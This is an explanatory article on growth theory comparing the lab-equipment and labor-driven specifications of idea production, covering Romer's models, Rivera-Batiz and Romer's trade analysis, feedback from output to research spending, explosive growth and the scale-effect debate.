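# The lab-equipment specification of idea production in growth theory

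## How growth theory explains the production of ideas

Growth theory is the branch of economics that studies why output per person rises over decades and centuries. In the United States it has risen by about 2 percent a year for 150 years, and many growth theorists trace the rise ultimately to new ideas: designs, formulas, methods and programs that let people produce more with the same labor and materials. A model built on this view needs an equation for how ideas are produced, and the lab-equipment specification is one such equation. It treats goods as the input, so an economy gets more ideas by spending more of its output on instruments, materials, buildings and computing for research. In the older alternative, ideas come from researchers, whose supply determines how fast ideas are produced.

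### Why ideas differ from other goods

Most goods are rival, meaning that one person's use of them keeps others from using them. Ideas are non-rival, so any number of people can use the same idea at once. *Theories of Endogenous Growth* (Parker 2019) gives the example of a cookie recipe, which any number of kitchens can follow at the same moment, even though each bag of chocolate chips can be used only once.

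In *Endogenous Technological Change*, Paul Romer (1990) gave the example of a firm that spends 10,000 hours of engineering time designing a 20-megabyte disk drive, then builds a factory and hires 100 workers to make 100,000 drives a year. To double its output, the firm needs a second factory and another 100 workers, but it can reuse the design. Output therefore doubles when the rival inputs, factories and workers, double, which economists call constant returns to scale. If the firm instead spends 20,000 hours on the design, it gets a 30-megabyte drive that the same factories can make. Doubling the design work, factories and workers then triples the total storage capacity it ships, so returns to scale are increasing once ideas count among the inputs.

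If the firm sold each drive for what it costs to make one more, the revenue would cover the factory and the wages but not the engineers' design work. Romer therefore gave inventors in his model patents that allow a price above this cost, so that firms have a reason to pay for research.

Non-rivalry also means that income per person depends on the total stock of ideas, whereas it depends on the amount of capital per person. Jones (2022) illustrates this in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* by comparing a computer with a spreadsheet program. Making a million workers more productive with computers takes a million computers, but they can all use the same spreadsheet program once someone has written it.

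### From ideas to output

A production function for goods puts this into an equation:

Y = K^α·(AL)^(1−α)

Y is output, K is capital (machines and buildings), L is labor, and A is the stock of ideas. The exponent 1−α is the share of income that goes to labor, here 0.6. Doubling K and L doubles output. Doubling K, L and A together multiplies output by 2^1.6, or about three.

Economists call A labor-augmenting because it multiplies L, so doubling A has the same effect on output as doubling the workforce. Statistical agencies usually publish total factor productivity (TFP) instead, the part of output that measured capital and labor do not account for. In this equation TFP equals A^(1−α), so its growth rate is that of A multiplied by labor's share, 0.6. TFP growth of 0.9 percent a year therefore means that A grows by 1.5 percent.

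A 1 percent rise in A lifts output by 0.6 percent at once, and capital accumulation adds the rest. People invest part of the extra output, so the capital stock grows and output rises further. Rearranging the production function gives Y/L = (K/Y)^(α/(1−α))·A, so output per worker is up by the full 1 percent once the ratio of capital to output has returned to its old level. According to Jones, this ratio has been remarkably steady in the United States. Over long periods, output per worker therefore grows at about the rate of A, apart from changes in things like schooling that the equation leaves out.

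### The idea production function

What makes A grow? The idea production function is the equation that gives the flow of new ideas from the inputs to research and the ideas already known. With researchers as the input, it reads:

Ȧ = θ·S^λ·A^(1−β)

Ȧ is the increase in A per year, S is the number of researchers, and θ is a constant for how productive research is. The exponent λ is an elasticity, the percentage change in a result when one input rises by 1 percent and the others stay fixed. If researchers never duplicated each other's work, doubling their number would double the flow of ideas, and λ would be 1. Duplication lowers λ. At λ = 0.75, doubling the number of researchers raises the flow of ideas by only 68 percent. The worked examples below use λ = 1.

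The role of β is easier to see after dividing both sides by A:

Ȧ/A = θ·S^λ / A^β

The left side is now the growth rate of ideas. When β is positive, a given number of researchers produces slower growth as A rises, so β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. Old ideas can still help new research when β is positive. If β is between 0 and 1, a larger stock of ideas raises the flow of new ones, though less than in proportion. If β is above 1, the flow shrinks as the easy discoveries run out. (Many papers write the exponent on A in the equation for this flow as φ, which is 1 − β.) The value of β also depends on the unit of measurement, so an estimate based on TFP has to be multiplied by 0.6 to apply to labor-augmenting A.

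Romer set β to 0 and λ to 1. The growth rate is then θ·S, so a constant number of researchers sustains constant growth forever. Economists call such models fully endogenous because choices within the economy determine the long-run growth rate. In them, a subsidy that permanently moves people into research permanently raises the growth rate. Romer wrote that unbounded growth in the model "is more like an assumption than a result". The assumption was convenient, and Romer saw no evidence in recent history that research opportunities were diminishing.

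Charles Jones challenged that choice in 1995, in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*. The number of researchers had been rising for decades, so with β at 0, productivity growth should have risen too, but it had not. Later work on single technologies found the same pattern. The number of transistors on a chip grew by a steady 35 percent a year from the early 1970s, but Jones reports that by the end of the period the same doubling took 18 times the research effort. Jones (2019), in *Paul Romer*, also points out that with β at 0, growth no longer depends on the non-rivalry of ideas. It would go on forever even if ideas were as rival as machines, because the equation for ideas has exponential growth built in.

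### Growth when ideas get harder to find

With β above 0, steady growth needs a growing research effort. The exact rate comes from looking for a balanced growth path, a path on which every quantity in the model grows at a constant rate. On such a path Ȧ/A is constant, so the right-hand side of the equation, θ·S^λ / A^β, has to be constant too. That happens only if numerator and denominator grow equally fast. If the number of researchers grows at rate n, the numerator grows at λn. The denominator grows at β times the growth rate of A, which is g_A. Setting λn = β·g_A gives

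g_A = λn/β

Suppose λ = 1, the research workforce grows by 1 percent a year, and β = 3, which is roughly the value Jones gives for the US economy as a whole. The stock of ideas, A, then grows by a third of a percent a year. The research workforce doubles in about 70 years, and A rises by 26 percent over that time.

In the long run the number of researchers cannot grow faster than the population, so n equals the population growth rate. This is called semi-endogenous growth because people inside the economy produce all the ideas, but the long-run growth rate depends on population growth, which the model takes as given. Moving more people into research permanently raises the level of A but only temporarily raises its growth rate. The return to the long-run rate can be slow. If growth starts at 2 percent and its long-run rate is 1 percent, Jones calculates that half the gap closes in 14 years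 when β is 3, and in 203 years when β is 0.2, the estimate for computer chips.

A third of a percent is far below the 2 percent growth that Americans are used to, and Jones explains the gap with a rough breakdown of growth since the 1950s. Population growth contributed about 0.3 percentage points of the 2. A rising share of people in research added 0.7, longer schooling 0.5, a better allocation of talent and other resources 0.3, and higher employment 0.2. All of these except population growth have natural ceilings, because years of schooling and the share of people in research, for example, cannot rise forever. Jones's framework therefore implies that growth will eventually slow a great deal.

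The theory links a country's growth to the population of all the countries doing research, because ideas cross borders. Luxembourg therefore need not grow more slowly than Germany. In the theory, a shrinking population would slow growth, and fertility in the high-income countries, taken together, is already below replacement. If the number of researchers fell by 1 percent a year from now on, with β at 3 and ideas growing by 1 percent today, Jones's formula implies that A could never rise more than 59 percent above its present level.

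### When one input can stand in for another

So far, research has had one input besides existing ideas. With two such inputs, the result depends on how easily one can replace the other, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution, ε. The elasticity is the percentage by which buyers change the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1 percent.

Picture a laboratory where one biologist with one microscope produces one result a month. A standard formula covers every degree of substitution, with B biologists, M microscopes and equal weights on the two:

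Q = (½·B^ρ + ½·M^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (ε − 1)/ε

Now give the lab ten microscopes and no more biologists.

| Elasticity of substitution (ε) | Usual name | Results per month with 10 microscopes | Limit with endless microscopes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Leontief (fixed proportions) | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | Complements | 1.8 | 2 |
| 1 | Cobb-Douglas | 3.2 | None |
| Infinite | Perfect substitutes | 5.5 | None |

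In the Leontief case, the nine extra microscopes sit idle. With perfect substitutes, a microscope can do a biologist's job, and results rise linearly with the number of microscopes. The Cobb-Douglas case, the form used above for the production of goods, is the borderline case, with an elasticity of 1. Each extra microscope adds less than the last, but enough of them will produce any number of results. Below an elasticity of 1, the scarce biologist limits how many results the lab can produce. With an elasticity of 0.5, even a million microscopes cannot get the lab past two results a month.

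Such ceilings are the main reason to doubt that making one input cheap and abundant would transform research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) examines how far AI can speed up AI research. It lists human labor, computing power for experiments and data among the inputs that could hold progress back if other inputs cannot replace them.

### When growth speeds up by itself

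If the research input is fixed and units are chosen so that the constants drop out, the idea production function becomes Ȧ = A^(1−β), and the sign of β determines whether growth slows, stays constant or accelerates. Suppose the stock of ideas, A, initially grows by 2 percent a year. If β is 0.5, growth slows as ideas get harder to find, and A rises fourfold in a century. If β is 0, growth stays at 2 percent and A rises about 7.4-fold over the same period. If β is −0.5, each discovery makes the next one so much easier that the growth rate keeps rising. A quadruples in 50 years and, according to the equation, becomes infinite in year 100.

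That last case is explosive growth, in which the growth rate keeps rising because feedback loops outweigh diminishing returns. The infinity need not be literal. Jones notes that if there is a best possible technology, the economy reaches it in finite time. The acceleration before that point is what matters for a forecast.

The positive estimates of β imply that growth will not explode if research input is fixed, but the input may itself respond to A. If a 1 percent rise in A raises research input by x percent, and λ is 1, the exponent on A goes from 1 − β to 1 − β + x, and growth explodes if x is larger than β. Cunningham and colleagues use a more general form of this test, adding up the strength of every path by which more technology leads to faster technological progress. If the only input is human researchers, and better technology does not produce more humans, x is zero. If firms buy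 the input with output, or if the input is itself a technology, x is positive.

### People or things

The outcome therefore depends on what S stands for. Romer included only knowledge and trained people in the research equation, left out capital and ordinary labor, and called this "an extreme specification". In 1991 Romer and Luis Rivera-Batiz went to the other extreme with the lab-equipment model, in which research uses the same mix of inputs as the production of goods.

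Data on research have never cleanly separated researchers' labour from other inputs. Economists who test whether ideas are getting harder to find often use an "effective" number of researchers, which is research spending divided by a scientist's wage. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, explains that this is the number of scientists the money could hire if all of it went on wages. The actual number of researchers differs because part of the money buys equipment and materials.

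An equation for idea production can use either researchers or goods as the research input. While research staffs and budgets grow together, both choices give a forecaster much the same answer. AI that can do a researcher's work would make the answers differ, because the supply of research labor could multiply within a few years without a matching increase in instruments, materials and laboratories. If researchers are the input, the flow of ideas would jump as well. If goods are the input, it would rise only as fast as the economy could pay for more of them.

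## The lab-equipment specification and the labor-driven one it was set against

The lab-equipment specification comes from a paper about international trade, Rivera-Batiz and Romer's *Economic Integration and Endogenous Growth* (1991). Around 1990, many economists expected that a barrier to goods, ideas and people between Asia, Europe and North America would permanently slow growth, but they had no rigorous model to support this. Rivera-Batiz and Romer built two such models. The models share an equation for producing goods and differ only in the equation for producing ideas, so any difference in their results comes from the inputs to research.

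### Goods made with many kinds of machine

In both models an idea is a design for a new kind of machine, and A is the number of designs that exist. Firms make goods from skilled labor H (the paper's "human capital"), ordinary labor L, and a quantity x of each kind of machine:

Y = H^m · L^(1−α−m) · (x₁^α + x₂^α + … + x_A^α)

As before, α is capital's exponent. Skilled labor has the exponent m, and ordinary labor has the rest. (The paper uses other letters.)

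Each kind of machine runs into diminishing returns of its own, so variety pays. If α is one-third, 100 machines of a single kind add 100^(1/3), or 4.6, to the sum in brackets. Fifty machines of each of two kinds add 7.4, which is 59 percent more from the same amount of capital. When firms use every kind equally, each x is K/A, and the equation becomes

Y = K^α · A^(1−α) · H^m · L^(1−α−m)

This is the production function for goods from the previous section, with two kinds of labor instead of one. The number of designs therefore acts exactly like labor-augmenting productivity. This result depends on a strong simplification. As Romer pointed out in 1990, an extra dollar's worth of trucks does not change the productivity of computers in this equation, and new machines never make old ones obsolete.

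The idea that variety drives growth is much older than the equation. *Increasing Returns and New Developments in the Theory of Growth* (Romer 1989) traces it to the economist Allyn Young, who argued in the late 1920s that larger markets support a wider range of specialized inputs. Young had no workable model. Firms need some monopoly power to recover the fixed cost of a new good, so economists first needed a way to describe an economy of many small monopolies. In 1977 Avinash Dixit and Joseph Stiglitz supplied a convenient formula for consumers who like variety, and in 1982 Wilfred Ethier applied it to inputs in production.

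*Growth based on increasing returns due to specialization* (Romer 1987) used these tools to model growth through specialization. Rivera-Batiz and Romer cite that paper as an early version of the lab-equipment model. In *Division of Labor and Economic Growth*, Lavezzi (2001) reads Romer's paper as a formal version of Young's theory, but argues that it gives fixed costs too large a role and demand too small a one.

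### Two equations for new designs

The first equation for ideas comes from Romer's 1990 model:

Ȧ = δ·H_A·A

H_A is the skilled labor in research and δ is a constant for its productivity. In the general form Ȧ = θ·S^λ·A^(1−β), this is the case where λ is 1 and β is 0. Research uses no ordinary labor or machines, but it does draw on existing designs, and a researcher with twice as many to draw on produces new ones twice as fast. Romer argued that an engineer working today gets more done than an equally educated one from a century ago because other people have solved design problems in the intervening hundred years.

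Researchers pay nothing for the help they get from old designs, a benefit economists call a knowledge spillover. A patent on a widget stops competitors from making widgets, but they can still read the patent application and learn something that helps them design what Romer called a "wodget". Researchers and the owners of old designs couldn't both be paid the full value of what they add, because doubling both H_A and A quadruples the flow of designs, and the payments would total twice the value of the new designs. In the model, all the income from research goes to researchers.

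Rivera-Batiz and Romer called this equation the knowledge-driven specification. It is also the original labor-driven specification, since skilled people are the only input anyone has to hire or buy.

Their second equation gives research the same inputs as the production of goods, in the same proportions:

Ȧ = B · H^m · L^(1−α−m) · (x₁^α + x₂^α + … + x_A^α)

Here H, L and the x's stand for the people and machines in research, and B is a constant. The machines might be personal computers or oscilloscopes, which explains the name "lab equipment". Everything after B is the quantity of goods that the same people and machines would have made in a factory. With R for that quantity, the equation shrinks to

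Ȧ = B·R

In the general form, λ and β are now both 1, so A drops out. R is the quantity of goods the economy gives up when it moves people and machines from factories into research. Nobody has to manufacture those goods for use in a laboratory.

The two equations differ in how many goods the economy must give up for each new design as research expands. In the lab-equipment model, giving up one unit of goods yields B designs, however much research is already under way. In the labor-driven model, research draws skilled people out of the factories and leaves the ordinary workers and machines behind. Each skilled person who leaves reduces factory output by more than the last, so each new design requires giving up more goods.

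### From the cost of a design to the growth rate

Anyone can set up a research firm in the lab-equipment model, and a design costs 1/B units of goods. If patents sold for more than 1/B, research would be profitable and new firms would enter. If they sold for less, nobody would do research. So as long as anyone does research, a patent sells for 1/B. If B is 0.1, for example, a patent sells for 10 units of goods, regardless of wages or the size of the market.

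The price of a patent must also match the profit from owning it. The owner pays manufacturers one unit of goods for each machine and rents the machines out. The rent that brings the most profit is p = r/α, where r is the interest rate. With α at one-third, this is three times the interest on the machine's cost. If the owner rents out x machines, the patent is worth the present value of all future rent minus the cost of the machines:

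patent value = (p/r)·x − x = ((1−α)/α)·x

With α at one-third, that comes to 2x, so a patent worth 10 units corresponds to five machines. At an interest rate of 5 percent, each machine rents for 0.15 units a year, and the five bring in 0.75. Interest on the machines is 0.25, and the remaining 0.5 a year is worth 10 units at 5 percent.

Only one interest rate leads firms to rent exactly five machines. Suppose that rate is 5 percent and that it slips to 4. Rents fall too, firms want seven machines, and the patent is worth 14 units while a new design still costs 10. Everyone now wants to borrow money for research, which pushes the rate back up. At 6 percent, firms want only 3.8 machines, the patent is worth 7.6 units, and research stops. The algebra in the paper's appendix gives the rate as

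r = α^(1+α) · (1−α)^(1−α) · B^(1−α) · H^m · L^(1−α−m)

where H and L are now the skilled and ordinary labor of the whole economy. Everything on the right is either a feature of the technology or a number of people. Neither the growth rate nor the patience of savers appears, and in that sense technology alone determines the interest rate.

Savers then determine how fast the economy grows at that rate. On a balanced growth path,

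g = (r − d)/σ

The discount rate d measures impatience, the extra return people want just for waiting. The curvature σ measures how much they dislike uneven consumption over time. At σ = 2, people accept one more percentage point of consumption growth only if the interest rate is two points higher. With r at 5 percent, d at 2 percent and σ at 2, growth is 1.5 percent a year. If households became more patient, they would save more and fund more research, which would raise growth without changing the interest rate.

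The labor-driven model has no such separation. There a higher interest rate reduces the value of a patent, so skilled people leave research for the factories and growth slows. Combining this with the behavior of savers gives

g = (δH − Λd)/(1 + σΛ), where Λ = m/(α(1−α))

In the labor-driven model, the supply of skilled labor, H, affects growth, but more ordinary workers would raise only output, not its growth rate. In the lab-equipment model, the supply of ordinary workers also affects growth, because research uses both kinds of labor.

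### The textbook version

Textbooks strip the model down further. In his MIT lectures, Acemoglu (2016), in *14.452 Economic Growth*, has a single kind of labor and machines that wear out in one use, so there is no capital stock to keep track of. The equation for ideas is

Ȧ = η·Z

Z is research spending, the R of the earlier equation, and η does the work of B. With convenient units, each patent earns a profit of (1−α)L a year. At interest rate r it is worth (1−α)L/r, and free entry makes this equal to the cost of a design, 1/η. The interest rate is therefore η(1−α)L, and growth follows from the same formula for savers:

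g = (η(1−α)L − d)/σ

Output in this version is proportional to A, and research spending is a constant share of output. The flow of new designs therefore stays proportional to the stock, and the economy grows at a constant rate from the start. Growth can last because the economy produces more of the research input as it grows. If research instead depends on an input in fixed supply, such as scientists, Acemoglu notes that endogenous growth can continue only if past research keeps making them more productive. The labor-driven equation includes this effect through the A on its right-hand side, but growth can last in the lab-equipment version without it.

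The lab-equipment specification can do without spillovers, but the market economy still does too little research. Patent owners charge more for machines than the machines cost to make, so firms use too few of each kind, and the inventor's profit is less than the design is worth to society. Acemoglu shows that a planner who supplied machines at cost would choose faster growth, and that a subsidy to research or to the use of machines could raise growth in the market economy. With labor's share at 0.6, his formulas imply that the return on research would be 4.6 times as high under the planner. That is hard to believe of any real economy, and it comes from assuming that every machine is sold by a monopolist with no close competitor.

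In *The lab-equipment model*, Groth (2015) assumes that each lab spends goods at a steady rate and makes discoveries at random, on average one for every 1/η units spent. Those who fund a lab earn the profit from a patent only if the lab makes a discovery. Households spread their savings over many labs, so their risk averages out. This setup works neatly only if no two labs pursue the same invention and no lab learns from its own earlier work. Groth calls the second assumption "quite drastic" because innovation is cumulative.

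### The labor inside research goods

Groth traces the name "lab-equipment" to the absence of direct research labor in the textbook equation, which turns goods into ideas. The equation omits this labor only to save notation. A fuller version would give every sector its own labor and materials, with the same production function throughout apart from a productivity constant. Groth says that this version would fit intuition better and would not change the conclusions.

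The research equation in the 1991 paper explicitly includes both kinds of labor. With labor's share at 0.6, 60 cents of each dollar of research spending go to wages and 40 cents to renting machines, which also took labor to build. R is best understood as a budget that buys the economy's usual mixture of people and equipment.

The lab-equipment specification assumes that research uses people and machines in the same proportions as all other production, so a biology laboratory, a car factory and a restaurant would all have the same mix. Romer found it plausible that research relies more heavily on skilled people and knowledge than other production does. The labor-driven equation is more accurate on this point, though it goes too far by leaving out machines altogether.

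The lab-equipment equation also gives existing ideas no direct role in research. It implies, implausibly, that a laboratory would keep producing designs at the same rate if it kept all its staff and equipment but lost access to every blueprint, paper and manual behind the equipment. The labor-driven specification implies, also implausibly, that the same laboratory would produce no designs at all.

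Old ideas do help research indirectly in the lab-equipment model, because laboratories use machines that somebody had to design. Spreading the laboratories' capital evenly over all existing kinds of machine turns the research equation into

Ȧ = B · K^α · A^(1−α) · H^m · L^(1−α−m)

where K, H and L are the capital and labor in research. Now A is back, with an exponent of 0.6 when labor's share is 0.6. If the number of designs rises by 1 percent while the laboratories' staff and total capital stay the same, research output rises by 0.6 percent, because the same capital now comes in more kinds. The equation Ȧ = B·R contains the same effect out of sight, since R itself rises by 0.6 percent when the same people and capital become more productive. How much existing ideas help research, and so the value of β, therefore depends on whether one holds research spending fixed or the people and capital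 that it pays for.

### Trade in goods and trade in ideas

To see how these differences affect growth, Rivera-Batiz and Romer considered two identical economies separated by an impenetrable barrier. Merging the economies doubles the supply of both kinds of labor and raises growth in both models. Rivera-Batiz and Romer then opened the barrier in stages to find out which part of the merger raises growth.

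In a numerical example, capital, skilled labor and ordinary labor each have an exponent of one-third, the discount rate remains 2 percent and the curvature remains 2. With suitable values of δ and B, both models start from an interest rate of 5 percent and growth of 1.5 percent. In the labor-driven model, one-sixth of the skilled people then work in research.

Suppose first that goods can cross the border but ideas cannot, and that no one can learn a design by taking an imported machine apart. Researchers in the two countries now sell to the same customers, so they have reason to avoid duplicating each other's designs. In time each country has twice as many kinds of machine as it would have had alone. In the labor-driven model, this doubles the pay of skilled people in both research and manufacturing. A patent is worth twice as much because it now covers two markets, and skilled people in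 the factories work with twice as many kinds of machine. No one has a reason to switch jobs, so growth stays at 1.5 percent.

People are nonetheless richer. If the two countries had invented entirely different machines before the border opened, each can trade half of its machines for the other's on the first day. This multiplies output by 2^(2/3), a 59 percent increase, which is the same gain from variety as in the example of the 100 machines. Output rises further as each country builds up its stock of the new kinds. If the countries had invented the same machines, the gain comes more slowly, as their new designs diverge. Economists call this a level effect, because the path of output shifts upward without becoming steeper in the long run.

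Letting ideas cross the border as well raises the growth rate. Researchers in each country had been building on only half of the world's designs. With access to all of them, they produce new designs twice as fast, which alone would raise growth from 1.5 to 3 percent. Research also becomes more attractive relative to factory work, where the newly available ideas have no effect, so the share of skilled people in research rises from 17 to 21 percent and growth settles at 3.75 percent. A full merger would have the same result, because growth depends on δ multiplied by H, and doubling either one raises it equally.

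If ideas can cross the border but goods cannot, the effect depends on how much the two countries' inventions overlap. Without trade in goods, inventors have no reason to specialize. Sharing discoveries helps where they differ, but changes nothing in the extreme case where both countries have made the same ones. Rivera-Batiz and Romer give the example of the first overland routes to China in the Middle Ages. Moving goods cost too much for trade to matter much, but travelers brought back the principle of the magnetic compass and the formula for gunpowder.

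In the lab-equipment model, trade in goods alone is enough to raise growth. At the old interest rate of 5 percent, a patent would earn its owner 1 unit a year from two markets instead of 0.5 from one. The patent would then be worth 20 units, while a new design would still cost 10. In the labor-driven model, higher wages for skilled people close this gap by raising the cost of a design. In the lab-equipment model that cost is fixed, so the interest rate rises until firms in each country rent 2.5 machines of each kind instead of five. This brings the total for the two countries back to five and the value of the patent back to 10.

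Firms halve their demand when the interest rate rises by a factor of 2^(1−α), here 2^(2/3) or 1.59, so the rate goes from 5 to 7.9 percent. Households respond by saving more, and growth rises from 1.5 to (7.9 − 2)/2, or about 3 percent. With a labor share of 0.6 instead of two-thirds, it would rise to 2.8 percent. Opening the border to ideas as well does not raise growth further, because no laboratory uses ideas directly.

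| What crosses the border | Growth, labor-driven model | Growth, lab-equipment model |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| Goods | 1.5% | 3.0% |
| Goods and ideas | 3.75% | 3.0% |

In the lab-equipment model, trade in goods alone can raise the growth rate, whereas in the labor-driven model it makes countries richer only once, and faster growth requires the exchange of ideas. The lab-equipment model has no knowledge spillovers, so integration can raise growth without them. In both models, each design has a fixed cost. Integration keeps two countries from each paying to design the same machine, and the savings can fund further designs.

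A productivity gain in making goods raises growth only if it also makes the production of ideas more productive. Rivera-Batiz and Romer connect this to a more general point by the growth theorist Sergio Rebelo. In an economy where a single sector makes everything, higher productivity in that sector raises the growth rate. In Rebelo's two-sector example, one sector makes goods partly from an input in fixed supply, and the other makes an input that can accumulate without limit. Higher productivity in the goods sector then raises the level of output but not its growth rate. Trade in goods resembles the single-sector case in the lab-equipment model and the two-sector case in the labor-driven one.

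Devereux and Lapham (1993), in *The Stability of Economic Integration and Endogenous Growth*, later questioned the finding that goods trade alone leaves growth unchanged in the labor-driven model. They studied the path that the two economies follow after the border opens and found that, without flows of ideas, one country generally ends up doing all the research while the other specializes in manufacturing. The research equation suggests that this happens because each country's researchers can use only domestic designs. A country with slightly more designs therefore has slightly more productive researchers, which widens its lead.

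If the countries are identical, world growth in this outcome is always higher than it was in isolation. So even in the labor-driven model, trade in goods can raise growth by concentrating research in one place. If the countries start with different amounts of skilled labor, Devereux and Lapham find that world growth always ends up above the slower country's old rate, but not necessarily above the faster country's.

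*Economic Integration and Endogenous Growth Revisited* finds that goods trade without the exchange of ideas lowers long-run growth in the labor-driven model when one of the traded goods has imperfect competition. The unchanged 1.5 percent in the table therefore depends on the assumed market structure. The lab-equipment result is more robust within its own model, because a larger market must raise the interest rate when the cost of a design is fixed.

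Rivera-Batiz and Romer wrote that each equation captures some features of the world but "neither alone gives a complete description of R&D". They chose these two forms because both can be solved with simple algebra, and used both because relying on one would have misled them about trade. They also warned that their optimistic conclusions apply mainly to similar, developed regions, because trade between unlike countries can move resources either into research or out of it.

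They also had doubts about features the two equations share. Both equations leave out secrecy and races for the same patent, and both set λ to 1, although the authors expected duplicated work to lower it in practice. They also conceded that growth had risen over time by much less than the equations imply, the objection Jones made in 1995.

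## How research spending feeds on output

In the lab-equipment specification, an economy spends part of its output on research. New ideas raise output, and some of the extra output funds more research. The labor-driven specification lacks this economic feedback loop because better technology does not produce more researchers. For a given β, the loop makes growth faster, and if the loop is strong enough, growth becomes explosive.

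### The growth rate with feedback

Suppose that research spending, R, is a fixed share of output. Over long periods output per worker grows at the same rate as A, so total output grows at g_A + n, the growth rate of ideas plus that of the workforce. Research spending grows at that rate too. Dividing the lab-equipment equation by A gives

Ȧ/A = θ·R^λ / A^β

On a balanced growth path the numerator and the denominator grow equally fast, so λ(g_A + n) = β·g_A, and

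g_A = λn/(β − λ)

The labor-driven formula, λn/β, gives growth of a third of a percent a year when λ is 1, β is 3 and the workforce grows by 1 percent a year. The lab-equipment formula gives half a percent for the same values. The difference builds up in rounds. Workforce growth alone supports idea growth of a third of a percent, which makes research spending grow by an extra third of a percent a year. That extra spending growth supports another ninth of a percent of idea growth, and so on. The sum 1/3 + 1/9 + 1/27 + … is one-half.

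The loop takes time to reach full strength because a rise in A has its full effect on output, and so on research spending, only after the capital stock has grown too.

In the mixed specification, the research input is R^γ·S^(1−γ), where S is the number of researchers and γ is the share of goods. Goods grow at g_A + n and researchers at n, so the combined input grows at γ·g_A + n, and the formula becomes

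g_A = λn/(β − γλ)

With γ at 0.4 and the other numbers unchanged, growth is 0.38 percent a year. Setting γ to 0 gives the labor-driven formula, and setting it to 1 gives the lab-equipment one.

### Three regimes and a knife-edge

If β − γλ is positive, growth settles at the rate in the formula, and without workforce growth it fades toward zero. If β − γλ is zero, a constant workforce sustains constant growth, and a growing workforce makes the growth rate rise without limit. If β − γλ is negative, growth explodes even with a constant workforce. The formula then gives a negative number, which is meaningless as a forecast because the economy never reaches a balanced growth path.

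The lab-equipment specification can therefore produce explosive growth even when ideas are getting harder to find. With λ = 1, a constant workforce and initial growth of 2 percent a year, growth slows and A rises fourfold in a century if β is 1.5, whereas A becomes infinite in year 100 if β is 0.5. In both cases, each further one percent increase in A requires more goods than the last, but when β is 0.5, output rises faster than this requirement.

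The 1991 model, with λ and β both equal to 1, is exactly the zero case. Economists call this a knife-edge condition, because the slightest deviation changes the long-run result. In *The lab-equipment model*, Groth describes the condition as "hidden". It is not stated as an assumption about β, but follows from an equation in which doubling research spending doubles the flow of ideas and existing ideas have no separate effect. Goods and ideas, the two things the economy can produce more of, then have constant returns to scale, so doubling both doubles the output of both.

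How much a small departure from β = 1 matters depends on the horizon. Suppose the workforce is constant and growth starts at 2 percent. If β were 1.1, growth would take 500 years to fall to 1 percent. If β were 0.9, growth would reach 4 percent after 250 years and become infinite after 500. A model slightly off the knife-edge can therefore behave much like one on it for a century or more. With a growing workforce, the predictions of the knife-edge model fail much sooner.

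### The scale-effect objection

On the knife-edge, a bigger economy grows permanently faster. Dalgaard (2007), in *Endogenous growth through R&D*, derives this from a simple lab-equipment model in which households save a fixed share of income. If each idea costs η units of goods and research takes a share s of output, then

Ȧ/A = (s/η)·(Y/A)

Output per design, Y/A, is proportional to the number of workers, so the growth rate is too. A design costs the same however many people use it, and an economy with twice as many workers can pay for twice as many designs.

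The equation predicts that growth should rise with both the share of output spent on research and the size of the workforce. Dalgaard cites some support for the first prediction. In 1996 Walter Nonneman and Patrick Vanhoudt found that OECD countries with higher research shares grew faster. Their estimates imply a return on research of about 15 percent, not far from the 20 percent that Zvi Griliches had found by other methods. But in their model the faster growth is temporary, so the finding does not show that more research raises growth permanently.

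Cross-country data give little support to the second prediction. *In Search of Scale Effects in Trade and Growth* (Backus, Kehoe and Kehoe, 1991) compared growth across countries between 1970 and 1985. An economy with a hundred times the output of another, roughly the difference between the United States and New Zealand, grew only about 0.8 percentage points a year faster, and the statistical evidence for even that difference was weak. Growth also had little relation to the number of scientists and engineers or to research spending, though Backus, Kehoe and Kehoe thought poor data might be the reason.

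However, comparing countries is a weak test of the lab-equipment model. In the model, trade in goods lets each country benefit from machines invented elsewhere, so the relevant scale is the size of the whole trading area. Backus and colleagues recognized that a small country could grow as fast as a large one by importing specialized products. They did find that growth was related to trade within industries, in which countries buy and sell different varieties of similar goods.

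Changes over time are harder to explain away. In the knife-edge case, if the workforce grows by 1 percent a year, growth that starts at 2 percent should reach 5.4 percent after a century. Kruse-Andersen reports in *Testing R&D-Based Endogenous Growth Models* that US labor input more than doubled between 1960 and 2014, while research spending stayed between 2 and 3 percent of GDP. Productivity growth should therefore have more than doubled, but his estimate of it, which smooths out short-run swings, fell from over 2 percent to less than 0.5 percent.

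The scale effect fits the distant past better. Jones (1998), in *Growth*, notes that Michael Kremer found population and growth rising together over most of human history. But Kremer also showed that the same evidence fits models in which ideas get harder to find, so it does not establish the knife-edge assumption.

### Two replies

The semi-endogenous reply is to let β exceed λ. Dalgaard does this within the lab-equipment model by making the cost of an idea rise in proportion to A^σ, where A is the number of ideas already found. With λ at 1, this is the same as setting β to 1 + σ, and the long-run growth rate of A is n/σ. Suppose σ is 0.5 and n, the growth rate of the workforce, is 1 percent a year. A then grows by 2 percent a year, and output and research spending grow by 3 percent. Because the cost of an idea rises by 1 percent a year, the flow of new ideas grows by 2 percent, the same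 rate as A.

Scale and research policy then affect the level of income but not its long-run growth rate, as in the labor-driven version. In the same example, doubling the share of output spent on research would eventually make A four times as high as it would otherwise be, and growth would then return to 2 percent.

Many economists disliked the conclusion that policy cannot change long-run growth. In the late 1990s Alwyn Young, Pietro Peretto and others proposed a different reply, in which a larger population develops more products and so spreads its research more thinly. Some research creates new products, and the rest improves existing ones. If the number of products rises in proportion to population, each product keeps the same number of researchers and improves at the same rate. A larger population then has no effect on growth, but moving a larger share of people into research raises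 growth permanently.

Jones objected that this adds a second knife-edge condition to the first. If the number of products is proportional to L^b, the reply works only if b is exactly 1. If b is below 1, research per product keeps rising and the scale effect returns. If b is above 1, research per product keeps falling, and in the long run only population growth drives income growth. The models also still require existing ideas to help new research in exactly the proportion that Romer assumed in 1990. When Jones allowed both values to vary, almost every combination led either to explosive growth or to growth proportional to population growth.

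If b were 0.9 and the workforce grew by 1 percent a year, the rate at which products improve would rise only from 2 to 2.2 percent over a century. An approximate version of the product-variety reply could therefore describe recent history well even if Jones is right about the very long run.

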